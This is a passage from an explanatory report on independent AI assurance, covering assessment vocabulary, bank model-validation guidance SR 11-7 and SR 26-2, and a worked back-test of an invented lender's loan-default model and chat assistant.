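# Independent AI assurance: what a full assessment of a deployed system should include

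## What is independent AI assurance, and who carries it out?

Independent AI assurance is the work of outside assessors who gather evidence about an AI system and report their findings to people who have to rely on it. The system might score loan applications, sort hospital patients by urgency or answer customers' questions. The findings might go to a regulator, an investor, a board of directors or a company considering buying the system. These readers mostly want to know whether the system is accurate, secure and fair to different groups of people, and whether the organisation behind it has it under control.

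The term "assurance" comes from accountancy and had spread to cybersecurity and quality management before it was applied to AI, according to the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024). The department divides the work into measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy a system is. Communication is easy to overlook, but if a company tests its system thoroughly and doesn't share the results, outsiders have no more reason to trust it. The aim is what the department calls justified trust, meaning trust based on reliable evidence.

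Cybersecurity assessors and accountants have moved into AI assurance, while non-profit research groups and government institutes test the most capable models. Desai (2026) asks in *Schellman CEO* who audits the AI auditors, but has a commercial interest in the answer as the head of a cybersecurity assessment firm that sells accredited AI assurance. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the American accountants' body AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company announced a joint certification in October 2026. The two organisations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk of AI systems and agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own). The number of assurance firms depends on which companies are counted. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) gives two figures for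 the British market, over 524 companies and an estimated 161.

### A lender with two AI systems

An invented company that lends money to households will make the vocabulary easier to follow. Its own staff trained a model on records of past loans to estimate the probability that an applicant will default (fail to repay). The company rejects applicants whose estimated risk is above a cut-off.

The lender also runs a chat assistant on its website, which answers applicants' questions about the loans and the paperwork. The staff bought access to a general-purpose language model from a large AI company rather than training one themselves. They wrote instructions for it and connected it to the lender's product documents.

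The *model* is only the trained component. The *system* is the model together with its data, software, tools, users and the people who oversee it. A *developer* builds a model or system, and a *deployer* puts it to use on real people or tasks. The lender is both developer and deployer of the default model. It is the deployer of the assistant, which relies on another company's language model. The lender can show an assessor the records its staff used to train the default model, but not the language model's training data, which it has never seen.

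Suppose the lender states that, among last year's borrowers to whom the model gave a 5% risk of default, about 5% did default. *Verification* means confirming whether a specific claim is true, which the assessor does here by recounting from the loan records. *Validation* means testing whether the model performs well enough for its intended use, and where it fails to. Even if the 5% claim is true, the model may be unfit for the coming year if the lender is about to start lending to self-employed people, who hardly appear in its past records. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for testing and certification, distinguishes the two partly by time, with verification suited to claims about things that have already happened and validation to claims about a future use.

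*Evaluation* is a broader term. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses it for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. Counting how often the assistant misstates an interest rate is an evaluation, and so is studying how the lender's staff handle complaints.

An *audit* is a systematic examination of a system or organisation against stated criteria, by a qualified party. Under ISO/IEC's definition, the requirements are fixed before the audit begins. An auditor at the lender might check the records and the model's decisions against the law on discrimination in credit and the lender's own rule that a manager must approve every change to the model. An audit has to end with a finding about whether the lender met the requirements, whereas an evaluation can end with a number.

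*Certification* is a statement by an outside body that a product, process, person or management system meets a standard. When a lender issues such a statement about itself, ISO/IEC calls it a "declaration". A certificate applies only to what is in its scope, so one for the lender's management system (its policies, roles and reviews) is no evidence that its model predicts loan defaults well. *Accreditation* is a formal finding that an organisation is competent and impartial enough to certify, test or inspect others. In the UK, a national body called UKAS issues it. An assessor's accreditation doesn't show whether the lender's own model works well.

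### The parties to an assessment

ISO/IEC sort assessments by who performs them. In a *first-party* assessment, the provider checks its own product, as when the lender's data team tests the default model. The assessment is still first-party if the lender hires a consultant to do the testing but controls the work. A *second-party* assessor has a user's interest in the product, such as an investor who wants to buy a bundle of the lender's loans and examines the model that approved them. ISO/IEC also include consumer groups and regulators that act to protect consumers in this category. A *third-party* assessor is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product.

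The labels depend on which system is being assessed. The lender is the first party for its default model, but it was a second party when it tried out the language model before buying it. The labels do not depend on who signs the contract, so an assessor paid by the lender can still count as a third party if the lender has no control or authority over it, although the fee itself may give the lender some control.

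Definitions of "third-party" vary. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026), which presents a framework for such assessments, calls an assessor third-party if it is external to the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Taken literally, that includes the lender's own internal audit department. Below, "third-party" has ISO/IEC's narrower meaning.

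Accountants have a different trio in mind when they talk about three parties. Their rules come from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). Under the IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) and the framework that accompanies it, every assurance engagement involves a responsible party, a practitioner and intended users. At the lender:

- the responsible party is the lender, which answers for the model;
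- the practitioner is the assessor;
- the intended users are the people who will make decisions on the strength of the report, such as the investor or a regulator.

The lender may also use the report, but it cannot be the only intended user. The users can belong to the same company, as when the lender's board wants an outside view of what its managers have been telling it. The practitioner can never be either of the other two parties.

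This relation is the main difference between assurance and consulting, which the IAASB treats as a separate kind of job. A consultant advises the lender on how to improve its model, while an assessor tells someone else how far to believe the lender's claims.

Loan applicants bear the consequences when the model is wrong, but they may not be among the intended users of the assurance report. The IAASB allows the practitioner to limit the intended users to major stakeholders with significant and common interests when a very large number of people could read the report.

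An engagement also needs suitable criteria, meaning benchmarks that different practitioners could apply to the same facts with reasonably consistent results. For example, "The assistant gives the correct interest rate in at least 99 of 100 test questions" could meet this requirement, while "The assistant should be helpful" would not. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology similarly says that without technical standards, "we have advice, not assurance". By that strict measure, much of what firms now sell as AI assurance is probably advice, because the standards for AI are unfinished.

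### Limited and reasonable assurance

The IAASB recognises two levels of assurance, which differ in how much risk of a wrong conclusion the practitioner accepts.

For *reasonable assurance*, the practitioner gathers enough evidence to reduce that risk to an acceptably low level, then gives a positive opinion that the lender complied with the lending rules in all material respects. The practitioner might, for example, rerun the default model on a large sample of last year's applications and test whether managers approved each change to it. For *limited assurance*, the practitioner does less work, accepts more risk and reports in the negative, stating that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest that the lender broke the rules. This might involve interviewing staff, comparing summary figures from one year to the next, and investigating further only where something looks odd.

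A limited assurance conclusion, stated in the negative form "we found nothing", is weaker than it sounds because its value depends on how thorough the search was. The IAASB allows limited assurance to range from just above inconsequential to just below reasonable assurance, and a reader who sees only the conclusion cannot tell where in that range it falls. Reasonable assurance isn't certainty either, because practitioners test samples, use judgement and mostly work with evidence that is persuasive rather than conclusive.

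An important rule for AI is that practitioners may not relabel a job as limited assurance just because they cannot get the evidence for reasonable assurance. If the company behind the lender's language model refuses to answer questions that matter to the assessor's conclusion, the assessor has to qualify the conclusion, decline to give one, or consider withdrawing. Brundage and colleagues have since proposed a scale of four AI Assurance Levels for audits of the companies that build the most capable models.

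### Assurance or audit?

People use these terms less consistently than the vocabulary above suggests. Bogen (2025) observes in *Assessing AI* that people sometimes treat auditing, evaluation and assurance as the same thing and sometimes as quite different things, which leaves them with mismatched expectations of what they are getting.

Kim and colleagues distinguish assurance from audit in three ways. An audit examines an AI system's outcomes, while assurance also examines the processes that led to them. Audits mostly happen after deployment, but assurance continues throughout the system's life. They also consider audits more punitive, because auditors look for faults and broken rules, whereas assurance is constructive and involves working with the people responsible to reduce the risks.

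Brundage and colleagues use "audit" for much of what falls on the assurance side of that divide. Their auditors interview staff, read records of internal decisions, examine the company as a whole and keep monitoring after the first report. Their paper covers only companies that develop the most capable AI, which excludes the lender. But suppose that while the lender's data team is still adjusting the default model, an assessor interviews managers about how they approved it. This is assurance and goes beyond an audit under Kim and colleagues' definitions, but it could be part of an audit under Brundage and colleagues' general definition.

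The dispute is partly about connotation. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that earlier writers used "audit" for parts of what they call assurance, but they wanted a word that suggests improvement and willingness rather than compliance and punishment. That is a decent reason for naming a framework, but the name is a poor guide to what happens in a given engagement, since an auditor can also come in before launch and leave useful recommendations. The emphasis on improvement also conflicts with the distinction accountants draw between assurance and consulting, because an assessor who spends a year helping the lender repair its model will end up judging some of their own work.

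Both camps can accept treating audits as part of assurance. The IAASB treats the audit of accounts as one kind of assurance engagement, and Kim and colleagues agree that audits are a major element of assurance, but only one. In this report, *assurance* therefore means gathering and reporting evidence on whether an AI system, and the way an organisation runs it, can be trusted for a stated use. An *audit* is a form of assurance with stated criteria and a qualified examiner, and it may cover processes as well as outcomes, at any stage.

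### Why the developer's own tests are not enough

The lender's data team knows the default model better than any outside assessor will. Someone on the team remembers that the application form changed one March, and that "income" meant something different before then. An outsider might take weeks to discover this, or never discover it. In *Independent Evaluations* (2024), NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, says that internal assessors have better access to the relevant material. The agency also found that internal evaluation was more mature than independent evaluation at the time, and expected outside assessors to start from it in many cases.

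NTIA still judged self-assessment unlikely to be sufficient, partly because people who evaluate themselves may be more forgiving. Brundage and colleagues describe how AI companies' desire to launch puts safety teams under pressure to narrow the scope of their tests or sign off early. The result can be wrong even if nobody lies, because a team in a hurry can pick the easier test set or stop testing after the first good result.

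NTIA thought that pressing companies, such as the lender, to publish their own tests might make them examine themselves less rigorously, because they would expect outsiders to read the findings. This is plausible, but the comments NTIA cites came from a software trade association and an insurers' association, whose members would have to make the disclosures.

Even honest developers have blind spots. The people who built the chat assistant will test it with the questions that occur to them, in the vocabulary of people who work in lending, but applicants type half a sentence, write in a second language, or ask about something the product documents never mention. Brundage and colleagues point to research on groupthink, in which members of close teams keep their doubts to themselves and explain warnings away together. They also cite some direct evidence that outsiders help. Government testers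 in the UK and the US found safety problems in AI models before release, and the developers then dealt with them. These cases show that outsiders find problems, but not how often, or how many a better internal team would have found. Several of the paper's authors also have a stake in the question, because they work for organisations whose business is assessing AI.

Bogen treats independence as a matter of degree, with each degree suited to different uses. Insiders can be thorough, and they leave documents that others can check. A reasonably disinterested outsider can confirm that the system and the company's practices are as described. Only an assessor who is free to ask anything and describe the answers in any way can be expected to raise risks the company would rather not discuss. At the lender, these can be stages of one job. The data team hands over its test results, and the assessor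 repeats a sample of the tests. This is close to what accountants call an attestation engagement, where someone else has done the measuring. The assessor then runs tests that the lender did not choose and measures the results itself, which accountants call a direct engagement.

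## How do banks validate models, and how does AI assurance differ?

Banks were checking models long before AI assurance was sold as a service. They use models to decide who gets a loan, what a security is worth and how much capital to hold against losses. *Model risk management* is the set of rules and practices they use to control the harm from wrong or misused models. Most of it happens inside the bank, where one group of employees builds a model and another looks for flaws in it.

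In the United States, the federal agencies that supervise banks issue guidance on validating models. One of them, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), did so in 2000. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued a much fuller text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which bankers call SR 11-7 after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. It was a response to the 2008 financial crisis, according to *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker. Banks had relied on models that underestimated how closely losses would move together under stress.

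SR 11-7 lasted fifteen years, until the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it on 17 April 2026 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. The new guidance is 12 pages long, down from 21. It keeps the main ideas but drops most of the detail, so SR 11-7 is still the better account of how to validate a model.

### The parts of a validation

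Both texts divide validation into conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis.

To assess *conceptual soundness*, the validator examines the model's design, including why the developers chose these variables, what they assumed, and whether their data resemble the cases the model will be used on. At the lender, the validator should notice at this stage that the loan records include very few self-employed people. Under SR 11-7, validators also change the inputs slightly and check how much the output changes. If an applicant's estimated risk jumps from 4% to 9% when income falls by 1%, the model is unstable. They then try extreme values, and several changes at once, to find where the model stops working. In SR 26-2, the agencies accept that for some models, measuring interpretability or comparing the model with others may be more practical than examining its theory.

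*Ongoing monitoring* starts when the lender first uses the model for real decisions. Staff check that the incoming data are still accurate and complete, and that nobody has altered the code without approval. They compare the model's estimates with a benchmark, such as a credit bureau's data. The benchmark is also a prediction, so a disagreement doesn't prove the model wrong. The Federal Reserve and OCC warned that agreement can give a false degree of comfort.

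Staff also track overrides, the cases in which a loan officer goes against the model. Suppose officers approved 300 applicants whom the model would have rejected. The model estimated their average risk of default at 15%, but only 8% defaulted. Either the officers used information that the model doesn't have, or the model overstates risk above the cut-off. The two agencies considered frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently improve results, a common sign that a model needs rebuilding.

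*Outcomes analysis* is the comparison of the model's estimates with what actually happened. One form of it is the back-test.

### A back-test of the default model

SR 11-7 defines back-testing as comparing a model's forecasts with outcomes from a period that the developers did not use to build the model. The observation period has to match the forecast period. The lender's model estimates the chance that a borrower will default within twelve months, so the validator takes the loans from the first year after launch and waits until every one is twelve months old. Developers usually also test on a *holdout sample* of records they set aside while building the model. The agencies did not accept this as a substitute for back-testing, which makes sense if the records come from the same years as the training data, because both groups of borrowers lived through the same economy and filled in the same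 application form.

Suppose the lender made 7,000 loans that year to applicants below its cut-off of 12%. The validator sorts the loans by estimated risk and counts the defaults.

| Estimated risk | Loans | Average estimate | Expected defaults | Range if the model is right | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3% | 4,000 | 2% | 80 | 63 to 97 | 70 |
| 3% to 8% | 2,000 | 5% | 100 | 81 to 119 | 98 |
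| 8% to 12% | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 82 to 118 | 137 |
| All loans | 7,000 | 4% | 280 | 249 to 311 | 305 |

The range allows for chance. If *n* borrowers each have a probability *p* of defaulting, the expected number of defaults is *np* and the standard deviation is √(*np*(1 − *p*)). For the riskiest band, the standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.10 × 0.90), or about 9.5. About 95% of the time, the count should fall within 1.96 standard deviations of 100, or roughly 19 either way. The actual count of 137 is nearly four standard deviations above 100.

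The total is inside its range, so anyone who looked only at the bottom row would pass the model. The lender's claim about borrowers with a 5% risk also fits the data, since 98 of those 2,000 loans defaulted, or 4.9%. The model ranks the bands correctly too, with default rates of 1.75%, 4.9% and 13.7%. But the lender set its cut-off by the size of the estimate, not by the ranking. It meant to turn away anyone with a risk above 12%, yet it lent to a band of 1,000 borrowers who defaulted at a rate of 13.7%.

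The validator has to work out whether the gap comes from chance, a factor missing from the model or some other error in its design. The formula above assumes that one borrower's default is unrelated to another's. In a recession that assumption fails, and the true range is wider than the table shows. But a recession would probably have raised defaults in the other two bands too, and both came in slightly below expectation.

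So the validator examines the top band and finds 200 self-employed borrowers, a group the lender had only just begun to serve. The model predicted about 20 defaults among them, and there were 52. Among the other 800 borrowers, it predicted 80 and there were 85. The gap between 20 and 52 is too wide to be chance, even though a validator who checks enough groups will find some that look bad by chance. The lender can stop using the model for self-employed applicants while its data team rebuilds it.

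This took two years from launch, one to make the loans and one to let them age. The Federal Reserve and OCC recommended adding early-warning measures when forecasts take this long to check. The lender might track the share of borrowers who miss their first payment. When the rebuilt model is ready, the validator can run it alongside the old one and compare both models' forecasts with what borrowers did. If the new model does no better, it should not replace the old one yet.

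This kind of back-test includes only people who got a loan. Nobody finds out whether the rejected applicants would have repaid, so a model that wrongly turned away thousands of good borrowers could still pass. The 300 overrides provide a little information about that group, but they are a skewed sample because the officers picked them by hand.

### Effective challenge and internal audit

The guiding principle of SR 11-7 was *effective challenge*, meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limits and bring about changes. The Federal Reserve and OCC thought this depended on incentives, competence and influence. A validator whose bonus rises with the number of loans has the wrong incentives, and one who can't follow the statistics isn't competent to object. If the head of lending can ignore the validator's reports, good incentives and competence make little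 difference. People outside banking tend to forget the need for influence. The agencies suggested a practical sign of it, which was a record of cases in which the bank changed a model, or how it used one, because of a validation.

They also explained why complaints from the model's users are not enough. A manager will object loudly when the model keeps rejecting their customers, but is less likely to object when it approves too many.

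SR 26-2 keeps effective challenge, now defined by expertise, sufficient independence and organisational standing, but the agencies added that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure". In *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the law firm Orrick reads this as playing down independence. The agencies had already written in 2011 that independence was "not an end in itself", and they let developers do some of the validation if an independent party reviewed it, so the change is smaller than it looks. It still makes an outside assessor's work harder, because judging rigour means redoing part of the validation, while checking who reports to whom takes an afternoon.

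Internal audit provides a further check on the validators. Under SR 11-7, auditors tested whether validations happened on time, whether the bank's inventory of models was complete, and whether the bank had put suitable limits on models with known weaknesses. They did not repeat the validation. Auditors who had helped to validate a model could not also judge the bank's overall arrangements. Internal audit reported its findings to the board. SR 26-2 briefly describes a similar role for banks that include internal audit in this work.

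This is the closest thing inside a bank to assurance as accountants understand it, but it is still a first-party assessment. Validation by an outside consultant is normally first-party too, because SR 11-7 had the bank write down the scope and name someone inside the bank to evaluate the results.

### Materiality and bought models

No bank can do all this for every model. SR 26-2 ties the effort to a model's *materiality* and its inherent risk. Materiality combines exposure (how much of the business depends on the output) with purpose (what the bank uses the output for). Inherent risk rises with complexity, uncertain assumptions and poor data. The lender's default model affects every application, so it needs the full process. The bank may only need to list a model that forecasts how many calls the help desk will get, and watch whether it becomes more important. Banks should also look at their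 models together, because several can fail at once if they share data. An error in the lender's income records, for example, would affect every model that uses them.

A bank that buys a model still has to validate how it uses that model. Under SR 11-7, the bank was to require the vendor to explain the design, supply test results and state where the product might not work. If the vendor kept the code secret, the bank was to rely more on benchmarks and on changing the inputs to see how the outputs changed. It also needed a plan in case it lost the vendor. SR 26-2 covers this more briefly and applies the same principles even if the vendor withholds the code, data or method.

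Secrecy matters less for some tests than for others. If the lender had bought its default model, it could still have run the whole back-test above without seeing the code, because the test requires only the model's estimates and the repayment records.

### What the agencies changed in 2026

The Federal Reserve's 2011 letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, covered all the banks the Fed supervised, with allowance for their size. The agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in total assets. It may also be relevant to smaller banks that use many models or unusually complex ones.

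The definition of a model is also narrower, now requiring a "complex" quantitative method. It excludes simple arithmetic, such as the sums in a spreadsheet, and software that follows fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. In 2011 the agencies said spreadsheets that staff build for themselves were particularly prone to model risk.

The biggest change is that the agencies now state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote preserves their power to act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. An examiner therefore can't fault a bank just for departing from the guidance on back-testing, but could if the lack of testing led to unsafe lending.

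Banks had wanted something like this. The law firm Davis Polk writes that many people considered the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, too prescriptive. Orrick, another law firm, cites complaints that supervisors' expectations had become stricter than the agencies intended, especially for small banks. According to American Banker, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, had concluded that SR 11-7 was legally a rule even though it was labeled guidance.

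The looser wording in SR 26-2 makes it harder for outside assessors to find suitable criteria. SR 11-7 has a line to the effect that banks should review each model at least annually, which is easy to check against a list of dates. SR 26-2 has the kind of standard that requires a review to be "commensurate" with the risk, and two assessors could easily disagree about whether a review met it. The bank's own written policy is now probably the better criterion, as long as the assessor also checks whether the policy is good.

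Supervisors elsewhere have taken different approaches, and CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) describes international approaches as increasingly divergent. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23, in force since May 2024, defines a model to allow for qualitative outputs, which could include text. Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions names AI and machine learning in the definition of a model in its Guideline E-23. The final version, published in 2025, takes effect in May 2027 and applies to insurers as well as banks.

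### Is bank validation a one-off?

Under SR 11-7, validation continued after a model entered use, banks reviewed each model at least once a year, and any material change called for new validation. The agencies also considered it good practice to repeat the full process at fixed intervals. The US guidance as a whole never limited validation to a single check before launch, although people who compare the two fields sometimes describe it that way, in contrast with assurance that continues through a system's life.

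Describing bank validation as a one-off is more accurate if "validation" means only the work before first use, as bankers often use the word. The description has also become a little more accurate. SR 26-2 keeps monitoring as a core part of validation but sets no interval, so the timing depends on the model and on practical constraints. The OCC had already told small banks that its guidance did not require annual validation, according to a notice accompanying the new text, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). A bank could now repeat its review of a stable model as infrequently as every three years and still follow the guidance.

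### Which of the lender's systems does SR 26-2 cover?

The guidance is for banks, so suppose the lender belongs to one with more than $30 billion in assets. The default model is plainly within scope, because it applies statistics to an applicant's data and produces a number. The choice to reject everyone above 12% also belongs in the validation. That rule may resemble the fixed rules that the agencies exclude, but it acts on a statistical estimate, and the guidance covers how a bank uses its models.

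SR 26-2 does not cover the chat assistant. In a footnote, the agencies exclude generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", and leave banks to choose suitable controls under their general risk management. The assistant might not have met the wording of SR 11-7 either, since the older definition required a quantitative output, but banks had been applying that definition more broadly. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, says generative systems still need validation but tells its readers to stop citing SR 11-7 as the reason. It points to consumer-protection law, the rules on suppliers and the bank's own commitments as better grounds.

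In April, the agencies promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI. Such a request gathers views but imposes no requirements. In July, CRA still described it as planned.

Some supervisors have issued their own guidance for examining AI. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners in September. In November the OCC (2026) issued a framework for its own examiners, aimed mainly at generative and agentic systems. The framework uses the term "super intelligence" for AI, following a recent executive order.

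The OCC's examiners may grade a system by the consequences of failure, the decisions handed over to it and the degree of human oversight, rather than by its technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-following agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. It therefore matters a good deal whether the lender's assistant can only explain a loan or can also accept an application.

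Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out that the OCC's framework sets no expectations for banks, though it does indicate what an examiner may ask. A bank might document what the system may and may not do, and monitor rare but harmful failures as well as average performance. I would expect a chat assistant to do most of its damage through rare failures, since a badly wrong answer about repayments given to one applicant in a thousand will not show up in an average.

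### How AI assurance differs

A bank's validator and an outside AI assessor could run the same tests on the default model and still worry about different mistakes. SR 11-7 defined model risk as the potential for adverse consequences, such as financial loss, bad decisions and damage to the bank's reputation. SR 26-2 defines it as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences. If the model rejects an applicant who would have repaid, the lender loses some interest, and the applicant may lose the chance to replace a car they need for work. Model risk management is mostly about the lender's loss. Banks must also obey the law on discrimination in credit, but the tests for that are different. An assurance assessor can measure the applicant's loss directly if the criteria for the engagement include it.

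Banks organise validation around the model, although SR 11-7 also covered the model's input data and the reports produced from its output. AI assurance more often covers the whole system. If the assistant quotes last year's interest rate because nobody updated the product documents, a validator who tested only the language model would miss the fault.

A lender can check a credit model against outcomes because its records show whether each borrower defaulted. Some of the assistant's answers are even easier to check, since anyone can compare a quoted interest rate with the price list the same day. But no later event shows whether an explanation of the early-repayment fee was clear, or whether it put off someone who should have applied. To assess those answers, an assessor has to write test questions, decide in advance what a good answer contains and get people to mark the results. These judgements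 replace the default records and are much easier to dispute.

The assistant also changes faster than the lender's default model. The lender decides when to retrain the default model, and a manager approves it. With the assistant, the company that sells the language model may update it at any time, and so may the lender's staff rewrite the assistant's instructions. The assistant can also give different answers to the same question on the same day. A two-year back-test would therefore measure a system that was no longer in use.

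Bank validators and AI assurance assessors also report to different people. Validators and internal auditors write for the bank's managers and board, and for its supervisors. An investor who wants to buy the bank's loans would not normally see their reports, whereas an assurance report is written for outsiders like that investor. The restricted readership lets a validator list every weakness without revealing it to competitors or to people who want to game the model.

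### What to borrow, and what banks do better

The requirement that validators have influence is probably the most useful thing AI assurance could take from banks. An assessor can ask the lender for three occasions when a test result changed a model, delayed a launch or restricted a use. A company that can't name any may have excellent models, but more likely it ignores its testers' findings.

Assessors should also fix acceptable ranges before looking at the results, as banks do. If the lender had seen the 137 defaults before choosing a range, it might well have found a reason to accept 140. A complete inventory is also easy to request, and without one an assessor can't choose to examine the systems that were left out. The rule on bought products applies almost unchanged to the chat assistant. The lender needs to show that the assistant correctly answers questions from the lender's own applicants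 using the lender's own documents, whatever the vendor's test scores. It can't validate the language model in general, and doesn't need to.

Banks have some advantages that an outside assessor can't easily reproduce. Their validators are still there years later, when the loans come due. Under SR 11-7, control staff had the authority to restrict a model's use, whereas an outside assessor can only write a critical report and hope someone acts on it. The agencies also noted the added cost of hiring outsiders.

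Neither guidance document contains figures on whether banks that validate thoroughly lose less money to bad models. The comparison would be difficult to make, because thorough banks are likely to be careful in other ways too. The case for copying them therefore rests on the logic of their methods. I find that logic strong for the loan-default model, because repayment records eventually show when a forecast was bad. It is weaker for the assistant, where the organisational methods are the most worth copying.

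## What should a comprehensive assessment cover?

A bank's validator starts with an inventory of models and a policy on how to examine them. An outside assessor often starts with a vaguer request, such as "check our AI", and has to turn it into a written scope before testing anything. Otherwise, readers of the report will assume the assessment covered things that it didn't.

### Setting the scope

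The scope begins with the intended use. The lender uses its default model to reject personal-loan applicants whose estimated risk is above 12%. If the marketing team also uses the scores to choose who gets a leaflet, that is a separate use, and the assessor has to test it or exclude it from the scope. Asking the marketing team is safer than relying on the data team's description, because the data team may not know about this use.

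The assessor also lists the people affected, including applicants, their guarantors, and the loan officers who use the scores. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) warns that an audit relying only on technical developers may miss harms that other people would recognise. It recommends stating which groups the assessor will consult once, which repeatedly, and why. For example, a debt adviser might mention that people give up on applying when the assistant brings up credit checks, which the assessor needs to know before writing the test questions.

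Recording the version and configuration takes more work for the assistant than for the default model, for which a version number, the cut-off and a list of data sources may be enough. Brundage and colleagues list settings that can change a system's behaviour while the underlying model stays the same, including its instructions, filters, memory, tools and the documents it searches. The assessor should record these settings with a date and check that they match the system applicants are using, not only the lender's test copy.

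The lender will suggest checking claims that it expects to pass, so the assessor should add claims that the intended users need. For example, an investor buying loans to self-employed people needs a claim about that group, even if the lender would rather report the average.

Finally, the assessor records what the assessment leaves out and why. Leaving out the help desk's call forecasts because they are low-risk is very different from leaving out the language model's training data because the vendor refused to share it. For a system that decides who gets credit, the lender would need a very good reason to exclude accuracy, differences between groups, security or monitoring after launch.

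### Why testing the model alone misleads

An assessor can be right about the component they tested and wrong about the risk. Brundage and colleagues call this an *abstraction error*, meaning a wrong conclusion that comes from treating a partial or simplified unit as if it were the whole. They describe four forms, all of which could occur at the lender:

- **Portfolio blindness.** The assessor tests the assistant on the public website, while call-centre staff use an older version that can open customers' accounts.
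- **Configuration drift.** The assessor tests the assistant in May. In June someone loosens a filter, and the May results no longer describe the system.
- **Safe components, unsafe assembly.** The language model works well and the product documents are correct, but the search tool finds the business-loan terms when an applicant asks about a personal loan.
- **Boundary mismatch.** The website is well protected, but the chat transcripts, which include applicants' incomes, are in a folder that every contractor can open.

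Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the company as a whole, including its digital systems, computing hardware and governance. *Digital systems* include the models, the software around them and the security safeguards. *Computing hardware* matters because a company could train or run a powerful model without announcing it, and gaps in its records of how it uses this hardware may mean it doesn't understand its own activities or is misleading the auditor. *Governance* covers who makes decisions, how staff respond to incidents and whether the culture tolerates cutting corners. Examining governance also helps the auditor judge how far to trust the company's documents, since a safety memo written the night before a launch deserves less weight.

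Brundage and colleagues would have auditors cover four categories of risk: intentional misuse, unintended system behaviour, information security, and emergent social phenomena such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. They compared this list with the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents. The list covered every incident except those that did not involve frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) or did not cause very significant harm. These exceptions are wide for anyone outside the leading AI companies. For example, an unfair rejection by the lender's default model would fall under the first exception.

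The proposal wasn't written for companies like the lender, but most of its reasoning about systems and governance still applies to the lender. The hardware questions are mostly which cloud provider the lender uses and who has the passwords. The risk categories need additions, because none mentions discrimination or an ordinary credit model that is inaccurate.

Brundage and colleagues also argue that an audit of a company that builds on a frontier model is fully credible only if someone has audited that model too. This requirement is too strict for some claims. The lender's assessor can test whether the assistant quotes the correct interest rate without knowing how the vendor trained the language model. But testing the assistant can't show whether the vendor keeps applicants' messages, so the requirement is right for claims like that.

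### How to examine one system

Kim and colleagues follow a single system from the original idea to daily use, which is closer to what a lender would commission. Their assessor first identifies who fills each of six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and impacted communities. For the default model, a leader might be the head of lending, the end-users are loan officers, and the impacted community is the applicants and the groups that represent them. One person may have several roles.

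A *responsibility matrix* is a grid that records how much responsibility each of these roles had at each stage of the system's life, from deciding whether it is worth building to monitoring it in use. Kim and colleagues leave the cells blank in their template because the answers depend on the system. The assessor uses the completed grid to decide whom to question about each stage. If no one was responsible for monitoring, the assessor records that as a finding.

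In the interviews, everyone answers general questions about their part in each stage and what they would change. They also answer questions specific to their role. For example, leaders explain what would make them shut the system down, and end-users explain how they use its output to make a decision. The assessor also collects data, code, models and documents, and can check what people said against them.

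The assessor then fills in a *maturity matrix*, a table of best practices covering 41 topics. Each topic gets separate grades for the team's process and for the outcome, on a scale of Lagging, Basic, Intermediate and Industry-Leading. Suppose the lender has a thorough written plan for monitoring the default model, but nobody has put it into practice. The process could earn Intermediate while the outcome is Lagging. An assessor who only read documents or only tested the model would miss this gap.

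The *report template* has places for the scope, the people interviewed, the material reviewed, the ratings and recommendations. The assessor takes each recommendation from the description of the next grade up. The system as a whole gets one of four ratings:

1. The assessor had inadequate access.
2. The system falls short of baseline expectations.
3. It meets the baseline, but there is no evidence that it meets best practice.
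4. It meets best practice.

The lowest grade in a stage determines that stage's rating, and the lowest stage rating determines the overall rating. A single Lagging among the 82 grades therefore limits the lender to a 2. This prevents a company from using excellent paperwork to make up for having no plan to deal with harm. But all topics count equally, so poor paperwork can also give an otherwise well-run system a low rating.

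The access rule causes more trouble, because the whole system gets a 1 if lack of access leaves even one topic ungraded. The lender has never seen the language model's training data, so its assistant would get a 1 however well it worked, unless the assessor dropped or replaced the questions about that data. Three of the experts Kim and colleagues interviewed suggested changes for companies that use someone else's model, such as skipping stages or adding a role for "integrators".

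### Two trials and six experts

Kim and colleagues tried the framework on two real systems, each in an organisation with more than 1,000 employees. One was a private firm's tool for tagging business documents so that staff could process them faster. The researchers interviewed four employees and learned that leaders had pushed for the project to show that the business was doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it was feasible. The team had not properly consulted the intended users, and a designer described "building something that no one was asking for". The firm never deployed the tool and had abandoned it by the time of the trial.

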